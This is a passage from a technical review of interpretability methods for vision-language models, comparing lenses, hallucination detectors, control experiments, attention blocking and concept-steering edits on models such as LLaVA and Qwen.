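Present objects ranked well above absent ones with either lens, and the gaps were wider with the logit lens. They also ranked above absent objects named in the question, although the model answered "yes" to every question about an absent object.

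The question came before the image in this experiment, so the image positions could attend to the word "lamp". The author suggests that an echo of the question explains the improvement from 430 to 111. Repeating the experiment with the image first would test this explanation, because that order rules out such an echo.

Even words for the unnamed absent objects ranked in the top 1.4% of the vocabulary with the Jacobian lens. A random token would have a median rank of about 16,000. Common object names probably rank fairly high at image positions whatever the picture shows, so a researcher who counted every word in the top 500 would report objects of all three kinds.

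The three medians could have other explanations. The post doesn't say whether the questions named the present objects. If they did, part of those objects' advantage could come from the prompt. Words also differ in their usual rank, so the cleanest comparison of named and unnamed objects uses the same word on the same picture. The author corrected for each word's average score only in a separate experiment on CLIP's encoder.

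### Comparing the caption's word with the image

Internal confidence looks up an object's word in a fixed matrix. Phukan and colleagues (2025) proposed Contextual Lens, which instead takes the decoder's state at the word in the generated text and compares it with the image states. Park and Li adapted it from whole sentences to single objects:

s_CL(o) = max_i cos(h_i^l, h_o^l′),

where h_o^l′ is the state at the object's word in the caption after layer l′. Like LatentLens, it uses the state of a word in context. But this context is the model's own description of the same picture, and the state at the word has already drawn on the image through attention.

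GLSim, Park and Li's own detector, combines two similarities. For the local one, the logit lens selects the K image positions where the object's word has the highest probability, and the detector averages their cosine similarity to the state at the word:

s_local(o) = (1/K) Σ_(i in top K) cos(h_i^l, h_o^l′).

For the global one, it compares the word with the state at the last token of the prompt, which has access to the whole image:

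s_global(o) = cos(h_last^l, h_o^l′).

The final score is w s_global + (1 − w) s_local, with w = 0.6 and K = 32 for LLaVA. In a picture of a birthday party, LLaVA mentioned a dining table that wasn't there. The global similarity was high, since tables suit such scenes, but the local similarity was low. For the handbag on the motorcycle, the global similarity was low and the local similarity was high.

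The next table compares these detectors by AUROC in per cent. The first two columns of results come from Park and Li, and the others come from Chen and colleagues. Objects365 is a dataset with 365 object classes.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Objects365 | LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO (re-test) | Gemma 4 E4B, COCO | Mean of six models, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 63.7 | 62.9 | 72.4 | 65.4 | 70.3 |
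| Internal confidence | 72.9 | 68.7 | 78.6 | 69.8 | 76.2 |
| Contextual Lens | 75.4 | 63.2 | 79.3 | 53.9 | 73.2 |
| GLSim | 83.7 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 80.2 | 79.5 |
| Position in the caption | – | – | 83.4 | 72.2 | 79.7 |

The last row is a baseline from Chen and colleagues that counts how many tokens into the caption the object's word appears, because hallucinations tend to come late. It uses neither the image nor the model's states, yet on average it did as well as GLSim and better than the other detectors in the table. A good AUROC on captions is therefore weak evidence that a detector uses the image.

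Contextual vectors do not always improve on the vocabulary. Contextual Lens did better than internal confidence on LLaVA-1.5 with COCO, did worse than it with Objects365, and performed close to chance on Gemma 4 E4B.

In GLSim, the global similarity score alone reached 79.3% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, slightly more than the local score's 78.8%. The global score compares two text positions, so it involves no readout of the image positions. The logit lens is still good at finding the right patches for the local score, which fell to 66.3% when Park and Li selected patches by attention instead.

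Chen and colleagues then tested how much the detectors depend on position in LLaVA-1.5-13B. They removed the sentences before an object's word, which moves the word earlier but also removes their content. They also tried replacing those sentences with neutral text of a similar kind, which removes most of the content but hardly changes the position. From the difference between the two, they estimate that position accounts for about 20% of the change in Contextual Lens's score and 67% of the change in GLSim's. Internal confidence can't depend on position in this way, because the caption comes after the image.

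They also asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first. Hallucinations then came earlier in the caption, and the position baseline lost its advantage. Internal confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim held up better than detectors based on attention, which did little better than chance.

Another of their experiments bears on whether the lens or the state is wrong. They replaced the picture with a blank grey one, kept the caption up to the hallucinated word, and checked whether the model still predicted that word. If it did, the hallucination probably came from language. Internal confidence and the other detectors that use internal states were clearly better than output probability at catching these hallucinations, but had no clear advantage on those that changed with the image. This fits the handbag example. The image states can contradict a word that the decoder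 invents from the preceding text, but if the states themselves are misleading, a lens applied to them will probably give a misleading reading too.

### A closed list always gives an answer

Many readouts avoid commas and word fragments by considering only a list of candidate words. For a list C, the restricted probability of a word is

p_C(w) = p(w) / Σ_(v in C) p(v).

These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.0008 over the full vocabulary, and "cat" and "car" have 0.0001 each. On a list of these three words, "dog" gets 80%, even though the three words together had only 0.1% of the probability over the full vocabulary. Readers can't see this unless the researcher also reports that total.

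In *Revisit What You See*, Cho and Kim (2025) found that visual tokens decoded to the name of an object in the photograph much more often when the candidate words were limited to a list of objects. They decoded 173,173 visual tokens from the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for 500 COCO photographs. The top word named an object in the photograph for 2.03% of the visual tokens with the full vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, and for 40.44% with a list of 176 object words. When they counted a match anywhere in the top 30 words, the shares were 21.72% with the full vocabulary and 89.24% with the list.

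The increase shows that words for objects in the picture often rank above other object words, even when function words rank above them all. But the scores should be compared with chance. The 176 words cover 62 categories, so a picture with three of these categories has about eight correct words. A random order would put a correct word first for 4.5% of tokens and in the top 30 for about 78%, which makes the 89.24% much less impressive than it looks. For the top word, a random order is a lenient comparison, because people appear in roughly half of COCO's photographs and a lens that always returned "person" could score around 50%. A match with any object in the photograph also doesn't show that the word fits the patch.

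Each time the model generates a word, ReVisiT, the decoding method Cho and Kim built on this result, lists the words whose probability is at least a fraction α of the most likely word's. It decodes the visual tokens over this list, selects the one whose distribution is closest to the model's current prediction, and uses it to adjust that prediction. If the right word isn't on the list, no visual token can add it. The selection also favours visual tokens that already agree with the model, and with hundreds of positions to choose from, some agreement is likely by chance. Cho and Kim report that ReVisiT still improves captions, but the selected token's word is not independent evidence that the object is in the image.

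A detector by Hu and colleagues has the same limitation. It scores each rare class by its best match over all the patches, then adds the k highest-scoring classes to the prompt as "detected", even if the picture contains none of the rare classes.

A closed list of answers is reasonable if one of them must be right. VELens, the probe in *Encoded but Unused*, ranks "yellow" against other colours for an object known to be there, such as a car, which nearly always has some colour. A list of objects needs a "none of these" option with its own threshold.

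### Controls

Each of these errors has a control that would reveal it. The table lists studies that used one, some of them only in part.

| Control | Error it guards against | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Image before the question | Words that come from the prompt | Jiang and colleagues; *Encoded but Unused* |
| Blank or missing image | Words the model would produce anyway | Chen and colleagues; Cho and Kim, for the model's output |
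| Baseline for each word | Words that score high on every picture | Huang and Wang; the LessWrong post, for CLIP only |
| Fixed layer and threshold | Choosing the setting that gives the right answer | Park and Li, for the layers; Jiang and colleagues, for the threshold |
| Plausible absent objects | A test that is too easy | Jiang and colleagues; Park and Li; Chen and colleagues |

With the blank picture and the original caption, internal confidence fell to chance or below in LLaVA-1.5-13B, and Contextual Lens and GLSim fell to just above chance, so all three depend on the image. Cho and Kim compared the model's output probabilities with and without the image. On average, objects in the photograph scored higher than absent ones with the image (24.5 against 20.2), but lower without it (21.8 against 22.7).

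A lens may behave oddly on a blank image because it is an unusual input. A mismatched photograph better tests whether a word fits this picture or just photographs in general. The researcher keeps the word and the readout but substitutes another photograph without the object, preferably of a similar scene. Jiang and colleagues had most of the data for this test because they scored all 80 COCO words on 5,000 photographs. However, they pooled the words when they compared present and absent objects, so differences between words could affect the comparison.

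The choice of absent objects matters as much as the choice of photographs. In a kitchen, a giraffe is easier to rule out than a microwave. Objects hallucinated in the model's own captions make a demanding test because they were plausible enough for the model to mention. But they still differ from the real objects in some ways. Chen and colleagues suggest that models mention large, obvious objects first and hallucinate more among the small ones, so a readout could do well on this test just by responding to size.

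For a single word in a single picture, most of these controls fit into one calculation. With the image first and the layer fixed in advance, the researcher computes the word's score for the picture, s(w, x), and for n similar photographs x_1, …, x_n without the object. The proportion

(1 + number of photographs with s(w, x_j) ≥ s(w, x)) / (n + 1)

then shows how unusual the score is for that word. A maximum over positions causes no bias here, provided that the comparison photographs get the same maximum. If "dog" scores higher in the picture than in all of 999 photographs without dogs, the proportion is 0.001. The researcher still has to allow for the number of words tested. With 77 absent classes and a cut-off of 0.05, about four would pass by chance in every picture.

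## Whether the model uses what can be read

A decoded word can pass all of these controls and still have no effect on what the model writes. When a lens returns "red" at the token positions covering a traffic light, a researcher might make any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning for a red traffic light | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The states differ between red lights and other lights | Any method that separates them over many pictures |
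| Readable | A particular lens or probe recovers "red" | The error rates of that method |
| Used | The answer would change if this part of the state changed | Blocking or editing the state |
| Reported | The model writes that the light is red | The text |

A method can fail to read information that is present. With the Jacobian lens, Lee and colleagues decoded a dog's patches as "dog" from layer 12 of GLM 5.2, which reversed the impression the logit lens had given. Trained probes also miss information. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares its probes with 1,000 versions retrained on shuffled answers, and cautions that scoring no better than the retrained versions does not mean the information is absent. Its probes used features averaged over the picture, and that average may hardly change when a red ball and a blue ball trade places, even though the vectors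 at the two positions change.

Information can also be readable but not used. The clearest case is the states at the image positions after the decoder's last layer, which a lens can decode but which cannot affect the text. A model can also use information without reporting it. A model asked for the capital of the country whose flag is in the picture may answer "Ottawa" without mentioning Canada. Huang and Wang found that editing concepts inside the model can change its answers to multi-step questions like this one.

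The four claims don't always hold in this order. In Krojer and colleagues' model with Llama 3 and SigLIP, the logit lens found a fitting word for only 7% of visual tokens, yet GPT-4o rated its captions at least 6.6 out of 10. The model was evidently using information that the logit lens did not reveal. A model can also report an object for which its states contain little evidence, as hallucinations show.

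### Blocking attention from the object

Information can leave an image position only through attention, so researchers can test whether the model uses a route by blocking it. They mask chosen pairs of positions, just as the causal mask blocks attention to later positions. The receiving position's other attention weights then grow, because the weights must still add up to 1. If the blocked positions had 20% of the weight, every other weight rises by a quarter, which may itself disturb the model a little.

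Neo and colleagues did this in LLaVA-1.5 with 100 images and questions such as "What is on the bed?". They started the model's reply with "It is a" and checked the next token. The table gives accuracy relative to the unblocked model when the last position of the prompt could not attend to certain visual tokens.

| Blocked visual tokens | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
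| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All the others | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Blocking the object and its neighbours lowered relative accuracy most in the middle-to-late layers, to 0.82. Neo and colleagues conclude that the model extracts object information directly in those layers. In the early layers, only the rest of the picture mattered.

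However, the model kept two-thirds of its correct answers even with the direct route blocked in every layer. It kept only 13% when Neo and colleagues replaced the same tokens with an average vector at the input. So for roughly half of the questions, the information must have left the object's positions and reached the answer another way, through the question's positions or through other visual tokens.

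They also tested a suggestion from earlier work that the model summarises the picture in the last row of visual tokens. Blocking attention from the rest of the image to that row had no effect (1.00 in every window), so the model does not need such a summary to name an object. The row may still contain one, because the experiment left the other routes open.

### Routes through the text

Two studies from November 2024 looked at the text positions. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used six types of question about photographs, with about 920 examples of each, nearly all of which the models answered correctly. They blocked attention in windows of nine layers and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer,

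100 × (p_after − p_before) / p_before.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, stopping the last position from attending to the image made almost no difference for most question types. Stopping it from attending to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30%. Stopping the question's positions from attending to the image had the largest effect. Doing so in layers 0 to 4 lowered the probability by about 60% on average, and doing so around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% for four of the six question types. Patches outside the relevant objects accounted for most of the early drop, and the objects' own patches for most of the later one. Information about the general scene, and then about the relevant objects, thus seems to move from the image to the question's positions, and the result then passes to the last position.

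Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied InternVL2-76B, an 80-layer model, on the request "describe the image". A language model listed the objects in the descriptions written with and without blocking, and the score was

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of objects in the new description that were also in the old one, and recall is the share of old objects that survived. Noise in the judging keeps this score at about 0.8 even when blocking hardly matters. When the generated words could not attend to the image in any layer, F1 was still 0.4 on 80 photographs. The model had only the image information stored at the positions of the request, and it could name the main objects but lost details. A bagel and a plastic spoon disappeared from one description, and a white military cap became black in another.

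Blocking the request's positions from the image gave an F1 of zero, which Kaduri and colleagues take as confirmation that those positions hold a compressed description of the image. Their examples suggest that refusals may explain at least part of this result, because the model repeatedly apologised or wrote that it had no access to visual content. The generated words could still attend to the image, but the request's positions had received no indication that there was one, which may have led the model to refuse. The 0.4 is better evidence of a compressed description.

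The details seem to come directly from the image. For 231 objects that went missing under blocking, attention from the object's words in layers 30 to 40 peaked within one visual token of the object 73% of the time. Letting the model attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40 brought F1 back to 0.75–0.81.

The three studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Many of Zhang and colleagues' questions name the object or list the possible answers, so the model can look up something specific at the question's positions. In "What is on the bed?", the prompt doesn't name the object, so the model has to retrieve more at the last position. A long description requires many details that the prompt doesn't ask about.

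In what was probably the same model, Wei and colleagues' caption recall was still low at layer 10 and peaked at layer 32. By then the question's positions had received most of the information they needed, so the layers where a lens reads the image positions best are not the ones the question's positions mainly draw on. In Neo and colleagues' smaller model, direct extraction comes later, at layers 15 to 24, closer to where the lens works well.

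Even a large effect of blocking doesn't show that the decoded word mattered, because blocking removes everything one position would have sent to another, including texture, location and whatever else the state contains. Testing whether "dog" mattered requires changing only the part of the state that encodes "dog".

### Removing a direction

Jiang and colleagues edited the image states to remove hallucinated objects. As with Saini and colleagues' text directions, the edit subtracts a component from the state, here the one along a vector t that represents the object:

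h′ = h − (h · t / t · t) t.

Removing this component reduced hallucinations on COCO photographs by up to 25.7% while preserving performance, so the component must have contributed to some of them. Removal is a fairly natural test because it takes away part of the state without adding anything foreign.

Removing one word's direction can also change the scores of other words. Suppose that "handbag" has the direction (1, 1) and "leather" has (1, 0). Removing "handbag" from the state (3, 2) leaves (0.5, −0.5), and the score for "leather" falls from 3 to 0.5. If a removal has no effect, the model may still use the information, because other directions may also encode it. For example, if LLaVA represents a person as a "skier", removing "person" could leave the description unchanged.

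### Swapping a dog for a cat

The small experiment that ranked words for present and absent objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B also used the Jacobian lens to swap one concept for another. The lens gives one direction for "dog" and another for "cat", and the edit swaps how much of each the state contains. After the edit, the model described a Dalmatian on a grassy field as a "cat with black and white spots standing on grass". When a dog and a cup were side by side, swapping the dog did not affect the cup. Swapping the directions for two words unrelated to the picture, at the same strength, had no effect.

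The edit has a dose, α, and α = 1 is an exact exchange. At that dose the model was undecided between the two animals, and the full change came at about 1.25 to 1.5. This allows a rough estimate of how much of the preference lies along the two directions. Let D be the amount of "dog" minus the amount of "cat" in the original state, and suppose that the model's preference for "dog" is

c D + r,

where r stands for everything else in the state that favours "dog". If the dose scales the exchange evenly, the edit changes D to (1 − 2α) D. At α = 1 the preference is −c D + r, and a tie means that r = c D. The two directions then carried half of the original preference and the rest of the state carried the other half. A model isn't linear, so the half is only indicative, but an exact exchange would have reversed the preference if the two directions had carried all of it. Huang and Wang's edits generally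 became stronger when they used more directions for each concept, which fits this.

The swap clearly shows that these directions can steer the answer. Whether the model normally relies on them is a different matter, for a reason that lies in how the lens works. For a small change δ to the state, the score of a word w later changes on average by about

d_w · δ,

where d_w is the word's Jacobian-lens vector. Among all changes of the same length, the one along d_w raises the score most. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) puts it, the vector is the steepest first-order steering direction. A researcher who pushes the state along the "cat" vector and gets "cat" has mostly confirmed that the approximation still holds for a large push.

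How much the model normally relies on a direction also depends on how much the state varies along it in ordinary pictures. Suppose that the preference for "dog" over "cat" is 3a + b, where a is 2 for dogs and −2 for cats, and b is only 0.1 or −0.1. The preference then depends almost entirely on a, yet setting b to −10 would still change the answer for a dog picture to "cat". An edit that uses values from real pictures avoids this problem, and the exact exchange at α = 1 nearly does too, because it uses amounts already in the state.

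We could learn more from the side effects of a swap, because the choice of direction doesn't guarantee them. When the experiment swapped "car" for "plane", the model also described a sky that was not in the photograph. The edited states may have represented a plane in flight, or the model may have simply been predicting text, since "in the sky" is a likely continuation once it has written "plane". The edit also changed the states at the prompt positions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the image states.

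Huang and Wang's multi-step questions are a better test. If changing "Canada" to "Japan" inside the model changed the answer from "Ottawa" to "Tokyo", the edit would have produced a word that it did not directly promote. The model's later computation would therefore have to use the edited concept as input. This result still wouldn't show how much the concept contributes to the answer when nobody edits it.

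Zhou, Zhang and Wang (*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) exchanged residual states, a test that needs no word directions. Across three models and twelve benchmarks, the evidence for the correct answer was readable in intermediate layers but had little effect on the output until the last layers. Only exchanging late states changed the answer. These late states were presumably at text positions, because late image states have almost no effect. An early exchange at a text position may fail because later layers keep bringing in information from the original picture, so its failure does not prove that the early state was useless.

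Zhou and colleagues also blurred the images step by step. A substantial share of predictions stayed the same throughout and still counted as correct, so a correct answer alone does not show that the model used the visual detail in question.

### VELens: evidence behind wrong answers

*Encoded but Unused*, by Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, divides wrong answers into two kinds. In a representation failure, the model's visual states lack the evidence for the correct answer. In a utilisation failure, the evidence is there but the model doesn't use it successfully.

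They tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,074 images with annotated objects. The questions asked for an object's colour, material or shape and listed all the options: 11 colours, 15 materials and 5 shapes. The image came before the question.

The VELens probe starts from the logit lens but uses ranks instead of probabilities. For a yellow car, it takes the best rank of four spellings of "yellow" (with and without a capital letter or a leading space) at each visual token in the car's box. The competing tokens are the spellings of the other ten colours, and the score is the share of them that rank lower than "yellow". If "yellow" ranks 900th in the vocabulary, a list of the top five words would miss it, but the score is still 0.95 if 38 of the 40 competing tokens rank lower.

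The score has an unusual baseline. The target gets the best of four ranks, while each competing token counts separately, so with random, independent ranks the average score would be 0.8. Real spellings of the same word tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the baseline somewhat. The probe can allow for this because its final step is trained. It averages the scores over the object's box, which gives one number per layer, and a logistic regression turns these into a probability:

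P(evidence) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ_l w_l S_l))).

Here S_l is the average score at layer l, and the weights w_l and b come from objects with known attributes. The best version uses separate weights for each attribute value.

On separate test data, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 for LLaVA's attributes and 0.87 to 0.94 for Qwen's. Jiang and colleagues' internal confidence measure reached 0.64 to 0.83. A linear classifier trained on the full states reached 0.83 to 0.94, nearly as high as VELens.

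A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. Attention from the object's word in the question to the object's box worked better than the rank method here, with an AUROC of 1.00 for LLaVA and 0.96 for Qwen, compared with 0.90 and 0.81 for ranks. The best combined results, 0.95 and 0.91, use ranks for the attribute and attention for the object, so they do not come only from reading image states.

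An error counts as a utilisation failure if both probes detect their evidence. By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were utilisation failures.

### The bounds and their assumption

The probe makes mistakes, so these shares could be wrong in either direction. Veikherman and colleagues derive limits by altering the images. One version adds noise to the object, which should weaken the evidence, and the other blurs everything around the object, which should make the evidence stand out. Let μ be the true share of utilisation failures among the errors, D the share of errors in which the probe detects evidence, and D₋ and D₊ the same share for the noisy and the emphasised images. The theorem is

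1 − (1 − D) / (1 − D₋) ≤ μ ≤ D / D₊.

For LLaVA, D is 0.844, so the probe finds no evidence in 156 out of 1,000 errors. The published lower bound of 77.5% implies that D₋ is about 0.31. If the probe correctly finds nothing in at least 69% of the errors where the evidence is missing, there can be at most 156 / 0.69, or about 225, such errors, and at least 775 must be utilisation failures. For Qwen, the same calculation with D = 0.70 and a D₋ of about 0.23 gives the published 61.0%. The upper bound rules out little, since it is about 95% for LLaVA with the reported D₊ of 0.888.

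This argument relies on the theorem's main assumption, that the probe's false-positive rate on errors without evidence, f, is no higher than its detection rate on the noisy images, D₋. Nobody can measure f directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence, but one can calculate the lower bound, 1 − (1 − D) / (1 − f), for other values of f.

| False-positive rate f | LLaVA, lower bound | Qwen, lower bound |
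|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| 31% (LLaVA) or 23% (Qwen), as assumed | 77.5% | 61.0% |
| 50% | 68.8% | 40.0% |
| 70% | 48.0% | 0% |
| 80% | 22.0% | 0% |

Even if the probe had a false-positive rate of 50%, utilisation failures would still be the majority for LLaVA, though they might no longer be for Qwen.

f could plausibly exceed D₋. Most bananas are yellow, so a state that represents a banana may rank "yellow" high even if it contains nothing about this banana's colour. The probe would then give a false positive based only on the object's identity. Noise over the object hides its identity as well as its colour, so it would remove many of these false positives, and D₋ would understate how common they are on clean images.

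The noise is heavy, since its strength of 30% is a variance, which gives a standard deviation of 0.55 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A person can still recognise the object, but the encoder may produce unusual states on which the probe fails for reasons that have little to do with missing evidence. In the assumption's favour, a noisy image will often retain some real evidence, which raises D₋. Repainting objects would be a more direct check. If a red car is repainted blue and the probe still detects "red", the detection comes from something other than the car's displayed colour.

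Some of the errors may come from the labels rather than from vision. Veikherman and colleagues merged the dataset's labels to get a short list of options, so "beige" counts as white and "octagonal" as triangular. A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" is therefore marked wrong. A probe trained on the same labels can learn this convention, and the model then appears to have encoded the right answer without using it. It would also help to know how often the model's wrong answer passes the probe. If both "red" and "green" pass for the same traffic light, the model's states are ambiguous, and it is misleading to say that the model ignored what it had encoded.

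### Turning up attention to the object

If the evidence is there, helping the model to reach it should correct some answers. Veikherman and colleagues added a constant α to the attention scores from the question's tokens to the visual tokens in the object's box, at every layer and head. If those tokens had a share w of the attention, their new share is

w′ = e^α w / (1 − w + e^α w).

Setting α = 2 multiplies the weights by about 7.4 before they are rescaled, which raises a share of 2% to 13%. This value was chosen because it made fewer than 5% of the previously correct answers wrong, compared with 10% at α = 3.

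The increase in attention corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe detected evidence and 12% of those where it did not. This difference supports the distinction but does not settle it, because the errors with detected evidence may also come from clearer pictures with larger objects, where errors are easier to correct by any means. Some corrections will also happen by chance. With 11 colours, a model that switches at random from a wrong colour to another will pick the right one a tenth of the time.

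Three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so more attention can't be the whole remedy. The near-perfect AUROC of the attention-based object probe suggests that the question's words already attend to the right region in at least some layers. For many errors, then, the problem may arise after the model has found the object.

### Evidence in a form the decoder cannot use

There may be another reason why so many errors remained. A trained probe can extract information that the decoder has no means of extracting. What a text position receives from the image in one attention head is

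Σ_j a_j W_V h_j,

where a_j is the attention weight of visual token j and W_V is the head's value matrix. If every W_V in the later layers nearly cancels the direction that distinguishes red from green, a classifier on h_j can still find the colour, but the text positions will hardly receive it. The probe is right that the information is present. But calling this a failure to use it suggests that the model could have done so with the weights it has.

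VELens is less open to this objection than most probes. It has only one weight per layer and a constant, so it can't learn a new direction for "red" and must use the one in the decoder's unembedding matrix. But to produce an answer, the decoder applies its value matrices, not the unembedding matrix, to image states, and the value matrices may respond to quite different directions.

A more specific problem is that VELens combines scores from the whole decoder. In Qwen, the evidence for colours and objects rises sharply near the end, when the image states have little or no remaining influence on the text. If "red" becomes readable only in the last two layers, the model could not have used it in that form, although the information must have been there earlier in another form. A probe restricted to the layers where image states still influence the text would give a fairer estimate of what was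 available.

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), which examines cases where a model's answer barely depends on the picture, a more flexible non-linear probe on the encoder's features beat a linear one by at most 0.02, so the signal was in a simple form. But the connector and decoder that come next may not be able to use it as easily as a classifier can.

The attention intervention is a better test of usability, because the decoder still produces the answer with its own weights. When the intervention corrected an error other than by chance, the evidence must have been in a form the decoder could use. Such errors make up a much smaller share than 84.4% or 70.0%.

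### Yes or no, and one or the other

Changing the question tests whether the model can use visual information, without intervening on its internal states. In the Dalmatian experiment, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes for all 39 images when asked "Is there a lamp in this image?" and similar questions about absent objects. It also answered yes for all 39 when the object was present. The same images and word pairs were then used to ask which of two objects was in the picture, such as a lamp or a dog, with each pair in both orders. By exact match, the model chose the object that was present in 75 of 78 cases. In two of the three misses, it answered "Dalmatian" where the expected word was "dog".

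So the model could use what it had about the picture when the question forced a comparison. The author, who had also found that absent objects ranked lower at the image positions, attributes the false answers to a bias towards "yes". A constant bias β would explain the contrast. If e is the evidence for an object, the model says yes whenever

e + β > 0,

and a large β makes this true for the lamp as well as the dog. In a choice between two objects the bias cancels:

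(e_dog + β) − (e_lamp + β) = e_dog − e_lamp.

However, the comparison requires less than the yes-or-no question. The model can choose the dog from strong evidence for a dog, without representing that there is no lamp. Adding a "neither" option and pictures that contain neither object would test whether the model represents that an object is absent.

It is also unusual for this model to answer yes every time. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Is there a …?" questions with 86.2% accuracy, whereas a model that always said yes would score 50% on a balanced test. The experiment that got only yes answers put the question before the image, and this order or the exact wording may have caused much of the bias.

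A constant bias may not be the full explanation either. Measured at each layer, the model's lean towards "yes" began to grow around layer 13 and peaked around layer 20, and the curves for present and absent objects were almost the same. If the evidence had counted as usual and a constant bias had outweighed it, the curve for present objects should have been clearly higher. The near-overlap suggests that the model gave the evidence very little weight when asked a yes-or-no question.
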